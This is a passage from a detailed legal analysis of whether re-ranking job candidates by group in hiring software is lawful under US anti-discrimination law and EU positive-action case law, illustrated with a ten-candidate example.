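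Timing matters under both readings. An employer that retrains its model in January for vacancies that open in March faces fairly little legal risk. An employer that sees four group A candidates at the top, changes the model and reruns it on the same ten people is doing something close to what New Haven did, although these candidates, unlike New Haven's firefighters, did not study for the ranking.

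### Where Kim draws the line

Wider recruitment passes Kim's test easily, since *Duffy* approved it. Replacing a model also fits the test well if the developer can say what was wrong with the old one. It is harder to defend software that automatically drops one feature after another until the racial gap is small enough. Kim considers this area of law uncertain, and thinks a model becomes more vulnerable to legal challenge the more it seems designed to produce proportional results regardless of anything else.

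She classes group minimums and most score adjustments as preferences. Two of her examples of strategies that probably break the law are selecting a fixed percentage of the top scorers in each racial group and changing scores by group so that successes are proportional. Both use a person's race in the decision itself to reach a target number. Her objection to the *Bostock* test would not help defend the group minimum, because the designers' obvious alternative is to omit the re-ranking step, which would leave A4 fourth.

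A bonus of .05 that matches a measured error is harder to judge. Powell's footnote supports it because the aim is accuracy, but the software would add .05 to every B candidate's score, including any that was already correct. If the developer can trace the error to a particular feature, removing that feature corrects the scores without using anyone's group. A tie-break does less harm than a bonus, but it still uses group alone to choose between A5 and B2.

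Kim leaves some room for using race when a model scores people. Suppose a career gap predicts poor performance for group A but means nothing for group B. A model that ignores group membership will misjudge one of the groups, but one that uses it can weight the gap differently for each. Kim sees strong arguments that this is lawful, because the model isn't designed to reach a set share for any group and it affects members of the same group differently. This part of her argument is the most open to challenge, because two people with identical CVs would get different scores based on their race. In 1978 the Supreme Court barred Los Angeles from charging female employees more for their pensions, even though women live longer on average, because Title VII protects individuals from even accurate generalisations about their sex.

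She also suggests that an employer might use software to apply a version of the Rooney Rule, under which American football teams must interview minority candidates for senior coaching jobs. If the screen has only five places, this is hard to reconcile with her own objection to proportional outcomes, because adding B2 means removing someone else. The employer could instead lengthen the screen to seven places for everyone, so that the recruiter sees both A4 and B2 and the order stays the same.

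### Candidates the scores cannot separate

Another way to avoid a preference is to stop treating the scores as an exact ranking. *Don't let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back* (Salem, Desai and Gupta, 2022) gives the example of three candidates with scores of 82, 68 and 67, two interview places, and scores that are accurate only to within 3 points. The first candidate is clearly ahead. The third may well be better than the second, but an employer that follows the scores will always reject the third.

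They propose a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs of candidates uncompared. The developer estimates a range for each candidate's true score and ranks one candidate above another only if their ranges do not overlap. The software first selects everyone who is not ranked below anybody else, then repeats this with those who remain. If a round produces more candidates than there are places, the software draws lots.

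The table applies this method to the ten-candidate list, counting ranges that just touch as overlapping. In one version, every score is accurate to within .02. In the other, the model was trained on few B candidates, so their scores are accurate only to within .05.

| Candidate | Range, all scores ±.02 | Chance of a place on the screen | Range, B scores ±.05 | Chance of a place on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
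| A1 | .90–.94 | 1 | .90–.94 | 1 |
| A2 | .88–.92 | 1 | .88–.92 | 1 |
| A3 | .86–.90 | 1 | .86–.90 | 1 |
| A4 | .84–.88 | 1/2 | .84–.88 | 1/3 |
| B1 | .83–.87 | 1/2 | .80–.90 | 1 |
| A5 | .81–.85 | 1/2 | .81–.85 | 1/3 |
| B2 | .80–.84 | 1/2 | .77–.87 | 1/3 |
| A6, B3, B4 | Lower | 0 | Lower | 0 |

If the ranges are equal, a candidate's group does not affect their chance. A4 has the same chance as B2, and losing the draw is not discrimination. But the average number of B candidates on the screen is still one, because B1's chance falls by as much as B2's rises. An employer that adopts the method to be honest about scores may be satisfied with this, but one that wants to increase representation may not be.

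The wider ranges for group B raise the average to 1.33, but they also bring back the legal problem. If A4 had the same score but belonged to group B, A4's range would be .81 to .91, which overlaps with A1's, and A4 would be certain of a place. The statistical reasoning is also open to question, because B1's true score could be as low as .80, yet only the top of the range helped B1 reach the screen. Salem and colleagues accept that a developer may use group data to set the ranges, and suggest that an outside vendor could do this and give the employer only the resulting order. The recruiter would then not see the group labels, but the effect on A4 would be the same.

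Their legal argument also differs from Kim's. They expect courts to treat many such company efforts as affirmative action plans, and they look for support in *Johnson* and in the older practice of treating close test scores as equal. An employer probably needs that support if it uses wider ranges for one group, but may not if its ranges are uniform, since it then prefers nobody.

### Neutral changes made for their racial effect

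A more basic objection to Kim's argument is about motive. Under *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), a government rule that never mentions race can still violate the Equal Protection Clause if officials adopted it for a discriminatory purpose, meaning at least partly because of its effect on a group and not merely in spite of that effect. A developer who picks a new model because it shows fewer candidates from group A is vulnerable under that test, even if the model never sees a group label.

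The leading recent dispute is about Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology in Fairfax County, Virginia, one of the most selective public schools in the country. The school board dropped the entrance exam and guaranteed places to each middle school, and the Asian American share of offers fell from around 70 percent to 54 percent. Parents sued, and a federal trial judge ruled for them in 2022 in *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board*. A divided Fourth Circuit reversed in 2023, mainly because Asian Americans' share of offers was still larger than their share of applicants.

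The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, dissented. The Association for Education Fairness' *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) quotes his objection that the Fourth Circuit's reasoning lets officials discriminate against a racial group "with impunity" if its members still do better than others. He warned that this reasoning would spread and serve as a blueprint for evading SFFA.

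Suppose a city police department redesigns its model to cut group A's places on the screen from four to three. Three of five is 60 percent, which equals A's share of the applicants. In the Fourth Circuit, A4's constitutional claim would fail before the court considered why the department made the change. Alito is right that a deliberate racial target could escape review in this way. But his argument would also expose efforts to remove unjustifiable barriers to challenge, unless courts distinguish between wanting to remove an unfair barrier and wanting to reduce a group's numbers.

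### The Montgomery County case

The Supreme Court agreed on October 19, 2026 to hear *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education*. The case concerns four selective middle schools in Maryland. In 2016 consultants told the school district that its admissions produced large racial and socioeconomic disparities and recommended new criteria. The district then began comparing pupils with others at similar schools, which made entry harder for those from high-performing schools, where many Asian American pupils were concentrated. The Association for Education Fairness, a parents' group, says the Asian American share of invitations to one of the four schools fell from 45.6 to 31.5 percent.

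The group sued in 2020. The district soon switched to a lottery for pupils who scored at or above the 85th percentile on a standard test, but it calculated the percentiles separately for schools with different poverty levels. The group's data suggest that children at the wealthiest schools had to reach the 93rd percentile district-wide to enter the lottery for the science programmes, while children at the poorest needed only the 60th. Recruitment software would do something similar if it compared candidates only with others from the same type of university.

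The trial court dismissed the challenge to the lottery, and the Fourth Circuit affirmed on February 3, 2026, following its *Coalition for TJ* decision. The Supreme Court will decide whether someone who alleges that a school district chose neutral criteria for a discriminatory purpose must first show that the criteria had a disparate impact on the targeted group. The First Circuit also requires this, while the Second and Third Circuits allow plaintiffs to prove discrimination in other ways. *Supreme Court takes case on K-12 admissions policies* (Modan, 2026) reports that the ruling should settle the disagreement. The school board calls its policy a colour-blind lottery, and its *Brief in Opposition* (2026) presents it as a response to the pandemic. ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026) said in October that the Court was expected to hear arguments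 in the coming months.

The ruling will directly affect only public bodies. A4 can already sue a private employer under Title VII without showing that group A as a whole did badly, because the Court reads that statute as protecting individuals. If the school board wins, private employers will therefore not gain a new defence. If the parents win, more courts will be able to examine why officials changed a selection rule, but the ruling might not settle which reasons are unlawful. Banks and colleagues read Alito's dissent as a sign that some justices may treat racial integration itself as a discriminatory purpose, though the Court has not yet held that it is one.

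### Removing proxies and adding them

A proxy is a feature that stands in for another, as a postcode may stand in for race. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, proposes judging models by how heavily they depend on proxies. Under his proposal, if two models predict a lawful goal equally well, the employer should use the one with the weaker total connection to protected characteristics. The employer should also remove any proxy it can without losing accuracy. Where removal would reduce accuracy slightly, he suggests that lawmakers could set a cap on proxies over time.

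He uses an example from lending to show how to find a proxy. A bank's model predicts default from a change of surname and the number of joint accounts. A statistician adds marital status, and the other two features stop contributing to the prediction. They had predicted default only because they indicated divorce. A recruitment developer could test in the same way whether career gaps are a proxy for sex, by adding sex to an experimental version of the model.

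Fagan's standard supports removing career gaps as a feature, but not adding a feature because it identifies B candidates. If only B candidates speak a certain language and the job does not require it, extra points for that language are in effect a score adjustment for B candidates. Fagan would treat using a near-perfect substitute for race as disparate treatment, whatever the user's intention. For weaker proxies, he also disregards intention and asks whether a less discriminatory model would achieve the same lawful goal. That makes his test easier to apply than a search for motive, but he assumes the goal is lawful, and he notes that pursuing racial diversity through neutral criteria has come into question since SFFA.

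His rule also depends on how the developer measures accuracy. If the model predicts ratings from biased supervisors, removing a proxy for race may make it less accurate at predicting those ratings, although it might have become better at finding good workers. Kim would address this problem by having the developer replace the ratings first.

### Whether retraining is safe

Banks and colleagues extend their warning about switching models to an employer that keeps its model but retrains it on reweighted data, in which some past cases count more than others. They think a court could call this racial discrimination under the reasoning of *Ricci*, and that the logic of *Callais* would allow the employer to consider race only to counter intentional discrimination. Kim takes the opposite view of a closely related technique, arguing that a developer can collect or sample extra cases from a minority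 group without classifying any applicant by race.

Banks and colleagues point out that a model can produce unequal results, or rely on proxies, without anyone considering race. People consider race only when they look at the results and act on them. If courts followed this reasoning fully, an employer that never checked its model would be safer from a claim of intentional discrimination than one that checked it and fixed a fault, although it could still face a disparate impact claim.

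That outcome would be hard to reconcile with *Ricci*, where the majority did not object when New Haven surveyed extra minority firefighters, a step much like reweighting. Banks and colleagues also acknowledge that a court could read *Ricci* narrowly because the city acted after the exam. They are predicting what the Supreme Court would do, and their warning is more convincing for some kinds of retraining than for others. If a model trained on few B candidates makes more mistakes about them, the employer can defend reweighting by showing a court those mistakes. It would be harder to defend increasing the weights until group B fills 40 percent of the screen, because the employer could show little besides that result.

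## Whether the US ban on adjusting test scores covers ranking algorithms

Title VII has a separate rule about test scores, which an employer can break even if a court accepts its affirmative action plan or agrees that its correction gives nobody a preference. Section 703(l), which Congress added in 1991, covers "employment related tests". It forbids an employer to change people's scores, set them different cutoffs or "otherwise alter the results" because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin (U.S. Code, 2011).

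A .05 bonus for every B candidate clearly adjusts a score, but it is less clear that a ranking model's score is an employment related test, and no court appears to have decided the question. A group minimum is also harder to classify because it changes the order of the list without changing any scores. Appeals courts have dealt with changes of order in cases about fire and police exams.

### Percentiles within each racial group

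By the late 1980s, the most widely used employment test in the US was the General Aptitude Test Battery, a set of twelve short tests of reasoning, perception and manual dexterity. According to Bent, the Department of Labor concluded from a statistical analysis that the battery could predict performance in all 12,000 jobs in the US economy, and began referring job seekers to employers based on their results. Using raw scores would have produced large racial gaps in referrals and probably disparate impact claims, so the department converted each score into a percentile within the candidate's own racial group. A raw score of 300 might put a white candidate at the 45th percentile and a Black candidate at the 83rd, in which case the Black candidate would get the referral.

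The table shows the ten-candidate list treated the same way. Each percentile is the share of the candidate's own group that scored no higher than the candidate. Candidates with equal percentiles are ranked by their original scores.

| Place by percentile | Candidate | Score | Percentile within own group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | .92 | 100 |
| 2 | B1 | .85 | 100 |
| 3 | A2 | .90 | 83 |
| 4 | B2 | .82 | 75 |
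| 5 | A3 | .88 | 67 |
| 6 | A4 | .86 | 50 |
| 7 | B3 | .74 | 50 |
| 8 | A5 | .83 | 33 |
| 9 | B4 | .70 | 25 |
| 10 | A6 | .80 | 17 |

The recruiter sees the same five people as under the group minimum, because ranking by percentile gives each group roughly its share of the applicants at any point down the list, and a 40 percent minimum does the same for group B. A group minimum can therefore closely reproduce the practice that Congress set out to ban, without changing any scores.

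Critics called adjusting test scores by race "race norming". President George H. W. Bush vetoed a civil rights bill in 1990 because he thought it would lead employers to hire by quota, and some people believed it would have required race norming. In 1991 Senator Alan Simpson introduced a bill against adjusting the results of "ability tests" by race or sex. It died in committee, but a bipartisan compromise later that year included a similar ban, with "employment related tests" in place of "ability tests".

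### Whether a model's score is a test

Bent argues that section 703(l) does not cover machine-learning models. The same 1991 Act uses the broader term "employment practice" in its rules on disparate impact, and the Americans with Disabilities Act refers to "employment tests or other selection criteria", so Congress knew how to cover more than tests. The debates in 1991 were about the aptitude battery and similar exams. Bent compares a model to an employer that, under a valid affirmative action plan, interviews white applicants with a school grade average of at least 3.0 and minority applicants with at least 2.75. Bent does not think a grade average is an employment related test, even when the cutoffs differ, and he takes the same view of a model that makes predictions from facts in a CV.

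He also gives a good example that supports applying the ban to algorithms. Suppose a city's promotion exam has a written part and a field part, and the written part predicts success well for white candidates but not for others, while the reverse is true of the field part. If the city weighted the written part at 75 percent for white candidates and 25 percent for everyone else, it would violate section 703(l), no matter how good its data were. A model that weights the same qualification differently for each group does much the same thing. It is hard to see why Congress would forbid this for an exam but allow it for software that makes the same prediction.

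The change in wording also weakens Bent's argument. Congress could have used Simpson's phrase "ability tests", or "professionally developed ability test", which was already in another part of Title VII, but the 1991 Act used neither. The fact that nobody in Congress was thinking about machine learning does little to help Bent, because in *Bostock* the Supreme Court followed the words of Title VII regardless of what legislators in 1964 had expected.

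Whether the ban covers a ranking algorithm may depend on what goes into its score. A timed coding exercise is a test in the ordinary sense. A recorded interview in which everyone answers the same questions is close to the oral part of New Haven's firefighter exam. A score built from job titles and past recruiters' clicks is much less like a test, since candidates aren't asked to do anything. Bent's argument is persuasive for this last kind of score and weak for the other two. Many products combine them, and an employer that adds .05 to a combined score changes the effect of any test included in it.

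### Changing the order without changing the scores

The Fifth Circuit's *Dean v. City of Shreveport* (2006) is the ruling on the practice closest to a group minimum. The Louisiana city required fire department applicants to score at least 75 on a civil service exam. It divided those who passed into three lists, one each for white men, Black men, and women, and ranked each list by score. It advanced equal numbers of men from the top of the two male lists to the next stage, and usually advanced every woman who had passed. White men who had passed but ranked too low on their list to advance sued.

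The city pointed out that everyone had faced the same pass mark. The Fifth Circuit replied that the city had used the scores a second time, to choose who went on to the next stage, and that separate lists had "the practical effect of requiring different cutoff scores". The scores also included extra points for military service and medical training, but the court still applied section 703(l). The section may therefore also apply when a vendor adds CV data to an exam mark.

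In the re-ranked list of ten, the lowest scores on the recruiter's screen are .88 for group A (A3) and .82 for group B (B2). A4 scored .86 and would have appeared on the screen as a B candidate. If the score counts as a test and only the top five get interviews, the group minimum violates section 703(l) under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning. If the recruiter can scroll down, the employer can argue that there is no cutoff. A4 would then have to rely on the words "otherwise alter the results" and argue that a ranking's result is its order, which the Fifth Circuit did not need to decide.

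Shreveport also shows that section 703(l) can defeat a plan with a strong remedial purpose. The city admitted that it had excluded minorities from its fire department for more than a century. In 1980, when it agreed in a court settlement to hire more Black firefighters, only 10 of its 270 firefighters were Black. The appeals court sent the constitutional claim back for more evidence on whether the city still needed the remedy, but said the hiring process would violate section 703(l) either way. An employer whose plan satisfies *Weber* and *Johnson* could likewise lose because of its method. It would be safer to set one cutoff for everybody and let a manager choose among those above it, as the Santa Clara director did when he appointed Diane Joyce.

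Employers can reply that section 703(l) does not bar lawful affirmative action, because the 1991 Act, which added the section, says that its amendments do not affect lawful affirmative action. The Ninth Circuit relied on that provision in *Officers for Justice v. Civil Service Commission* (1992) when it refused to read another 1991 amendment, the motivating-factor rule, as outlawing affirmative action. The Fifth Circuit did not discuss the provision when it applied section 703(l), so another court could still accept the argument. But the Department of Labor had adopted its percentiles partly to serve affirmative action goals, so a ban that exempted lawful affirmative action might not have reached them.

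### Adding points to correct an error

Under section 703(l), an employer cannot justify the .05 bonus as a correction, even if it has measured how far its model underrates B candidates. In the Seventh Circuit's *Chicago Firefighters Local 2 v. City of Chicago* (2001), Judge Richard Posner gave two examples of race norming. The first was raising Black candidates' scores so that both races had the same average. The second was adding 10 points to each Black candidate's score, perhaps because the employer believes Black candidates do the job as well as white candidates who score 10 points higher. Posner called the second forbidden too, even though it corrects for a test that underrates one group.

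The remark was not necessary to the decision, because Chicago had not added points to anyone's score. But it fits the statute, which bans adjusting scores on the basis of race and makes no exception for adjustments that improve accuracy. The remark also weakens Kim's suggestion that a model might weight career gaps differently for each group. Even if a court agreed that this weighting gave nobody a preference, it would still be an adjustment by race if the model's score counts as a test.

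Courts have been more flexible about physical tests. Bent cites a 2016 case in which the Fourth Circuit allowed a requirement of 30 push-ups for men and 14 for women because it considered the two standards equally hard to meet. The court relied on physiological differences between the sexes, so its reasoning is of little use to an employer that wants to adjust CV scores.

### Treating close scores as equal

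A tie-break resembles banding, in which an employer treats all scores within a range as equal. In *Bridgeport Guardians, Inc. v. City of Bridgeport*, the Second Circuit considered a Connecticut police exam for promotion to sergeant. According to the trial court, 68 percent of white candidates passed, compared with 30 percent of Black candidates and 46 percent of Hispanic candidates. If the department had filled its 19 sergeant vacancies in order of score, it would have promoted only white officers. The psychologist who designed the exam had advised the city to use bands because some differences in score meant little. The trial judge ordered promotions from within bands, and the Second Circuit affirmed in May 1991, several months before section 703(l) became law.

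San Francisco's police department used a sliding band. It calculated the width from the standard deviation of the scores, s, and the reliability of the exam, r, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when random error is smaller:

$$\text{band width} = 1.96 \times s\sqrt{1-r}$$

For the sergeants' exam, this came to 4 points, and the band included 52 of the 747 candidates. The city proposed to promote minority candidates within the band first. When none were left, it would promote the highest scorer, and the band would slide down to start at the next-highest score.

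The ten candidates' scores have a standard deviation of about .065, so a reliability of .9 gives a band of about .04. The first band starts with A1 and contains no B candidates, so A1 takes first place, and A2 takes second in the same way. The next band runs from A3's .88 down to .84 and includes B1, who goes ahead of A3. A3 takes fourth place. The band then runs from A4's .86 down to .82 and includes B2, who takes the last place on the screen. The group minimum produces the same order.

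The San Francisco trial judge accepted the bands but refused to let the city use race as the only way to choose within them. The city then added professional conduct, education, and training and experience as criteria, and the judge approved. The Ninth Circuit upheld this version but did not decide whether section 703(l) allowed it, because the police union had raised the point too late. A software tie-break that uses only group membership is closer to the plan the trial judge rejected.

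The Seventh Circuit did address section 703(l) in the Chicago case. The city had grouped promotion scores into bands, so a Black firefighter who scored 92 could count as equal to a white firefighter who scored 93. Posner compared this to a school switching from number grades to letter grades. He held that banding is not itself race norming, but would be if an employer adopted it to make lower Black scores look higher. So an employer is much safer if it sets the band width before anyone applies, based on how reliable its scores are, than if it widens the band until B2 gets in.

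But bands do not necessarily help group B. Suppose the employer gives one grade for scores of .90 and above, another for .80 to .89 and a third for anything lower. A1 and A2 get the top grade, and six people with the middle grade compete for the other three places. If the employer draws lots among the six, each has a one in two chance, and on average one B candidate appears on the screen, the same number as when candidates are ranked by score. If the employer takes B candidates first, B1 and B2 both get places, so group B's whole gain comes from choosing by group within the band.

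Choosing by race within the band is much harder to defend than the band itself. The employer can argue that the choice changed nobody's result, because all six candidates had the same grade. A4 can respond, as the white applicants did in Shreveport, that a candidate from group B needed only .80 to be sure of a place, while a candidate from group A needed more. The Seventh Circuit approved Chicago's bands without ruling separately on choices by race within them, so neither case settles whether the ban covers such choices.

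### Designing the test with race in mind

Model replacement has better support. In the Second Circuit case *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999), the county's two previous police entrance exams had produced severe racial gaps, and it had agreed with the Justice Department to develop a better one. It gave a new exam with 25 sections to more than 25,000 people. A committee of experts then compared combinations of sections, looking for one that predicted job performance well enough and had a small racial gap. They recommended using nine sections, and rejected another combination with a smaller gap because it was less closely related to the job.

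Sixty-eight applicants sued Nassau County, arguing that an exam designed to help Black candidates must discriminate against others. The Second Circuit ruled that the county had violated neither section 703(l) nor the Equal Protection Clause. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Hayden v. County of Nassau*, stresses that the exam's design took race into account. But the county scored everyone in the same way. A developer who builds several models and keeps an accurate one with a small racial gap does something very similar.

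Harned and Wallach's *Stretching Human Laws to Apply to Machines* (2020) describes a hiring model that a vendor built for Xerox without data on race. One of its best predictors of how long people would stay was commuting distance, which was closely tied to race, so Xerox had that information withheld as well. Harned and Wallach recommend letting developers use race while training a model, to find and reduce such effects, but hiding it from the model when it scores applicants. *Hayden* suggests that this would satisfy section 703(l), because two people with the same CV would get the same score.

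The Nassau ruling is hard to reconcile with a 1988 Ninth Circuit ruling that San Francisco discriminated when it changed the weights of the parts of a police exam to reduce the effect on minorities. Dropping a section, as Nassau did, amounts to giving it a weight of zero. One difference is that Nassau's experts rejected the combination of sections with the smallest gap because it was less valid, which made it easier to believe that they were trying to build a good test. Nassau also chose its sections after people had taken the exam. The Second Circuit accepted this ten years before the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, and a court today might be less willing to allow it.

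## The EU view that re-ranking is positive action and mostly goes too far

EU law has no counterpart to the American ban on adjusting test scores. An employer that re-ranks by sex or ethnic origin faces the general ban on direct discrimination, which has only a few written exceptions and none for good motives. If group B is women and the software takes A4 off the recruiter's screen because he is a man, the employer needs the exception for positive action. The European Court of Justice has read that exception narrowly since 1995, so lawyers who class re-ranking as positive action tend to conclude that most of it is unlawful. The main difficulty for their view is a 2000 ruling that let a German state guarantee women a share of job interviews.

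### What the treaty and the directives allow

Article 157(4) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU lets member states adopt measures "providing for specific advantages" that help the under-represented sex to work in an occupation, or that prevent or compensate for career disadvantages. Directive 2006/54, on sex equality at work, incorporates this rule by reference. Article 23 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also permits advantages "in favour of the under-represented sex". Article 5 of Directive 2000/43 allows "specific measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantages" linked to racial or ethnic origin, and Article 7 of Directive 2000/78 does the same for religion, disability, age and sexual orientation.

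Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Neutrality Fallacy* that all these provisions permit positive action but do not require it. The provisions are also addressed to member states, so an employer that wants to re-rank has to find a national law that allows it. Some countries require both public and private employers to take positive action, while others leave out the private sector. Germany's General Equal Treatment Act lets any employer take suitable and appropriate measures against existing disadvantages. A vendor that ships one re-ranking setting for the whole EU must therefore check 27 national laws, each of which must stay within the limits the Court has set.

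### Two ties, two results

The first case was *Kalanke* (1995). Bremen's parks department had shortlisted two employees, Eckhard Kalanke and Ms Glissmann, for a section manager's job. Management wanted Kalanke, but a conciliation board rated the two equally qualified, and a Bremen law then gave Glissmann the job because women were under-represented in that part of the service. The Court ruled that a law giving women "absolute and unconditional priority" went beyond the exception. Its main objection, which Poe (2023) quotes in *Why Fair Automated Hiring Systems Breach EU Non-Discrimination Law*, was that Bremen, by aiming for equal numbers of men and women at every level, had replaced equality of opportunity with the result that such equality is supposed to produce.

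Two years later, in *Marschall*, a teacher in North Rhine-Westphalia lost a promotion under almost the same rule, but with a savings clause that let a man's circumstances override the preference for a woman. The Court accepted this version, provided that every man as qualified as the women got an objective assessment of all his individual circumstances, using criteria that did not discriminate against women. It reasoned that employers tend to promote men over equally qualified women because of stereotypes, so two people with equal qualifications may not have equal chances.

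The candidates were equally qualified in both *Kalanke* and *Marschall*. Software that always puts a woman first in a tie therefore applies Bremen's rule, however small its margin. The employer can rely on *Marschall* only if the software has something that works like the savings clause.

### The Hesse law

The German state of Hesse passed a more elaborate law in 1993, and 46 members of its parliament challenged it. In *Badeck and Others* (2000), the European Court of Justice upheld every part that the German court asked about.

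Public bodies in Hesse had to draw up plans with binding two-year targets, and to earmark more than half the vacancies for women wherever women were under-represented. But a woman took priority only over an equally qualified man, only if the target required it, and only if no reason of "greater legal weight" favoured him. The state listed five such reasons, which covered people returning to public service after family work, part-timers with family duties who wanted full-time jobs, soldiers who had served at least twelve years, seriously disabled people and the long-term unemployed. The Court found the rules flexible enough, but left the German court to check that every candidate's personal situation was assessed objectively.

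Hesse counted women as under-represented if they were fewer than half the staff in a pay bracket. This test is more generous than the American comparison with qualified local workers. The employer with 20 B engineers out of 50 had no basis for a plan under *Johnson*, but if group B is women, it could show under-representation by Hesse's definition.

For some temporary academic posts, Hesse set the target at women's share of graduates in the discipline. The Court accepted this because the target reflected who actually had the training. LinkedIn similarly takes its target from the pool of qualified candidates. But even the academic targets could affect a decision only when candidates were equally qualified.

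The European Court of Justice also approved of how Hesse assessed qualifications. Assessors had to give credit for skills gained by caring for children or relatives, if the job called for those skills, and could not mark anyone down for part-time work or leave taken to provide care. Seniority counted only where it was relevant. These criteria apply to men too, but the Court recognised that they generally favour women and are meant to. A developer who drops career gaps from a scoring model for the same reason has good support in EU law, but a US court might treat that motive as discriminatory.

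### A chair in Gothenburg

The case closest to B2's move ahead of A4 is the European Court of Justice's *Abrahamsson and Anderson* (2000). Sweden had created 30 professorships to increase the number of female professors. For these posts, a university had to prefer a sufficiently qualified candidate of the under-represented sex over a better-qualified one of the other sex, unless the gap in qualifications was so wide that the appointment would no longer be objective.

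Eight people applied for one of the posts, a chair in hydrospheric science at the University of Gothenburg. The selection board gave Leif Anderson five votes and Ms Destouni three on scientific merit. When it took the special rule into account, it preferred Destouni by six votes to two. She withdrew, and the rector appointed Elisabet Fogelqvist, whom the board had placed third. Most of the board thought the difference between her and Anderson was considerable.

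The Court ruled that the Swedish regulation was incompatible with EU law. Nobody could say precisely how large a difference in qualifications was too large, so the choice among sufficiently qualified candidates ultimately depended on sex, even when the person chosen was less qualified. The newer and broader treaty article, now Article 157(4), did not justify the rule, because the Court considered the method disproportionate on any reading. The result was the same even though the rule covered only a limited number of posts, and senior ones.

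In the same judgment, the European Court of Justice slightly relaxed the requirement of equal merit. An employer may prefer the under-represented sex between candidates of "equivalent or substantially equivalent merits" if it also objectively assesses each candidate's personal situation. The Court did not explain how close merits must be to count as "substantially equivalent", but it required that criteria like Hesse's be transparent and open to review, to prevent arbitrary assessments.

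### Reserved posts in Oslo and an age limit in France

Norway is outside the EU but has agreed to follow much of its law, and the EFTA Court hears disputes about those obligations. Between 1998 and 2001, the University of Oslo reserved 29 of 179 postdoctoral appointments and 4 of 227 permanent academic posts for women, along with 20 research grants that the government had funded for this purpose. This led to *Case E-1/02, EFTA Surveillance Authority v. Norway*, and a 2004 commentary of the same name in the Common Market Law Review explains the reasoning.

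Norway argued that the posts were extra ones, so men had lost nothing. The judges thought the scheme would probably affect future vacancies for men. In January 2003 they ruled that Norway had broken the law, because the best-qualified person must in principle be able to get the job, and nobody had compared the women with any men. They ruled this way even though the scheme affected fewer than 2 percent of the permanent posts.

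In *Briheche* (2004), the Court of Justice ruled on a French age limit of 45 for a civil service exam. France waived the limit for widows who had not remarried and needed to work, but the interior ministry turned away Serge Briheche, a 48-year-old widower with a child to support. The Court held that France could not automatically favour widows over widowers in the same position, even though the waiver only let widows sit the exam and did not give them jobs.

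### The test, applied to the ten candidates

Together, the cases allow a preference if the group is under-represented in that type of job, the candidates are of equal or nearly equal merit, the preference is not automatic, and an individual's circumstances can override it. The burden on other candidates must also be proportionate to the aim.

A group minimum is hard to reconcile with nearly all of this. Unless the .04 gap between A4 and B2 is meaningless, the software ranks a less qualified candidate higher, as Gothenburg did. The minimum is also cruder than the Swedish regulation, which limited how large the gap could be. And with a screen of five, an employer can't guarantee two women and still have a working savings clause, which allows exceptions for individual men. Suppose A4 is seriously disabled and the employer decides that this outweighs the preference for B2. He goes back to fifth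 place, and the list no longer meets its minimum.

Adding .05 to every woman's score ranks any woman who is less than .05 behind a man above him. This margin is precise, unlike Sweden's, so a court could review it more easily. But precision resolves only part of the objection in *Abrahamsson*, because the woman preferred may still be the weaker candidate.

The tie-break at .01 does best on merit because a court could readily accept candidates that close as substantially equivalent. At .04, the employer would again need evidence that its scores cannot distinguish A4 from B2. Weerts and colleagues ask whether hiring a woman with a score of .90 over a man with .92 would count as positive action, and they worry that the apparent precision of scores makes it harder for judges to tell. As with banding in the US, an employer would be wise to set its margin in advance, based on the measured error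 in its scores.

An English employment tribunal ruled on an extreme version of this in 2019, when the UK was still in the EU. Cheshire Police had treated all 127 applicants who passed its interview stage as equally qualified, then gave priority to candidates from under-represented groups. Matthew Furlong, a white heterosexual man who had interviewed well, sued and won. The tribunal did not believe that all 127 were equally qualified. A pass mark can exclude unsuitable candidates without showing that the rest are equally good.

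Even a narrow tie-break needs a savings clause, which a developer could build in two ways. The first is to program a list of exceptions. *Badeck* gives this some support, since Hesse's overriding reasons were fixed legal categories. But the Court also wanted an assessment of each candidate's specific situation, and a list of five categories will miss most of what is particular about a person. The second is to have the software mark the near-ties and leave them to the recruiter. *An algorithmic framework for positive action* (Thomas, Zilka and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system like this, which accepts a candidate, rejects one, or flags someone as a candidate for positive action. On the example list, it might flag B1 and A4. The recruiter could then read both files and keep A4 in fourth place if he had been out of work for two years.

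Model replacement is much safer if the changes are like Hesse's, where the developer can say which criterion was removed and why it was irrelevant to the job. The transparency requirement could still be a problem for a complex model whose developer cannot explain how it treats career breaks. Wider recruitment is the safest of the five, as the Court generally accepts outreach, but an advertisement that only women may answer is riskier after the Oslo case.

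### Whether a shortlist is an opportunity or a result

The ruling in *Badeck* that may matter most to re-ranking concerns interviews. In sectors where women were under-represented, Hesse required public bodies to interview at least as many women as men, or every woman who applied, provided the women met the conditions for the post. The European Court of Justice approved this rule, though its press release on the case, *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-158/97* (2000), doesn't mention it. The Court reasoned that an interview is not a final result like an appointment or a promotion, but gives qualified women "additional opportunities" to enter working life.

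If all ten candidates in the example meet the conditions for the job, Hesse's rule is harder on men than the group minimum.

| Rule | Candidates interviewed | Men who lose an interview they would have had by score |
|---|---|---|
| Five interviews by score | A1, A2, A3, A4, B1 | – |
| Five interviews, group minimum | A1, A2, A3, B1, B2 | A4 |
| Five interviews, at least as many women as men | A1, A2, B1, B2, B3 | A3, A4 |
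| Every woman, plus the top four men | A1, A2, A3, A4, B1, B2, B3, B4 | None of the original five (A5 and A6, if the employer would have held eight anyway) |

An employer that uses re-ranking only to choose whom to interview can therefore argue that the Court has already approved a stronger measure. In *Fairness in Machine Learning as 'Algorithmic Positive Action'*, a short paper for a European workshop on algorithmic fairness, Müller (2023) interprets the case as allowing rigid quotas for traineeships and interviews because both come before access to the labour market.

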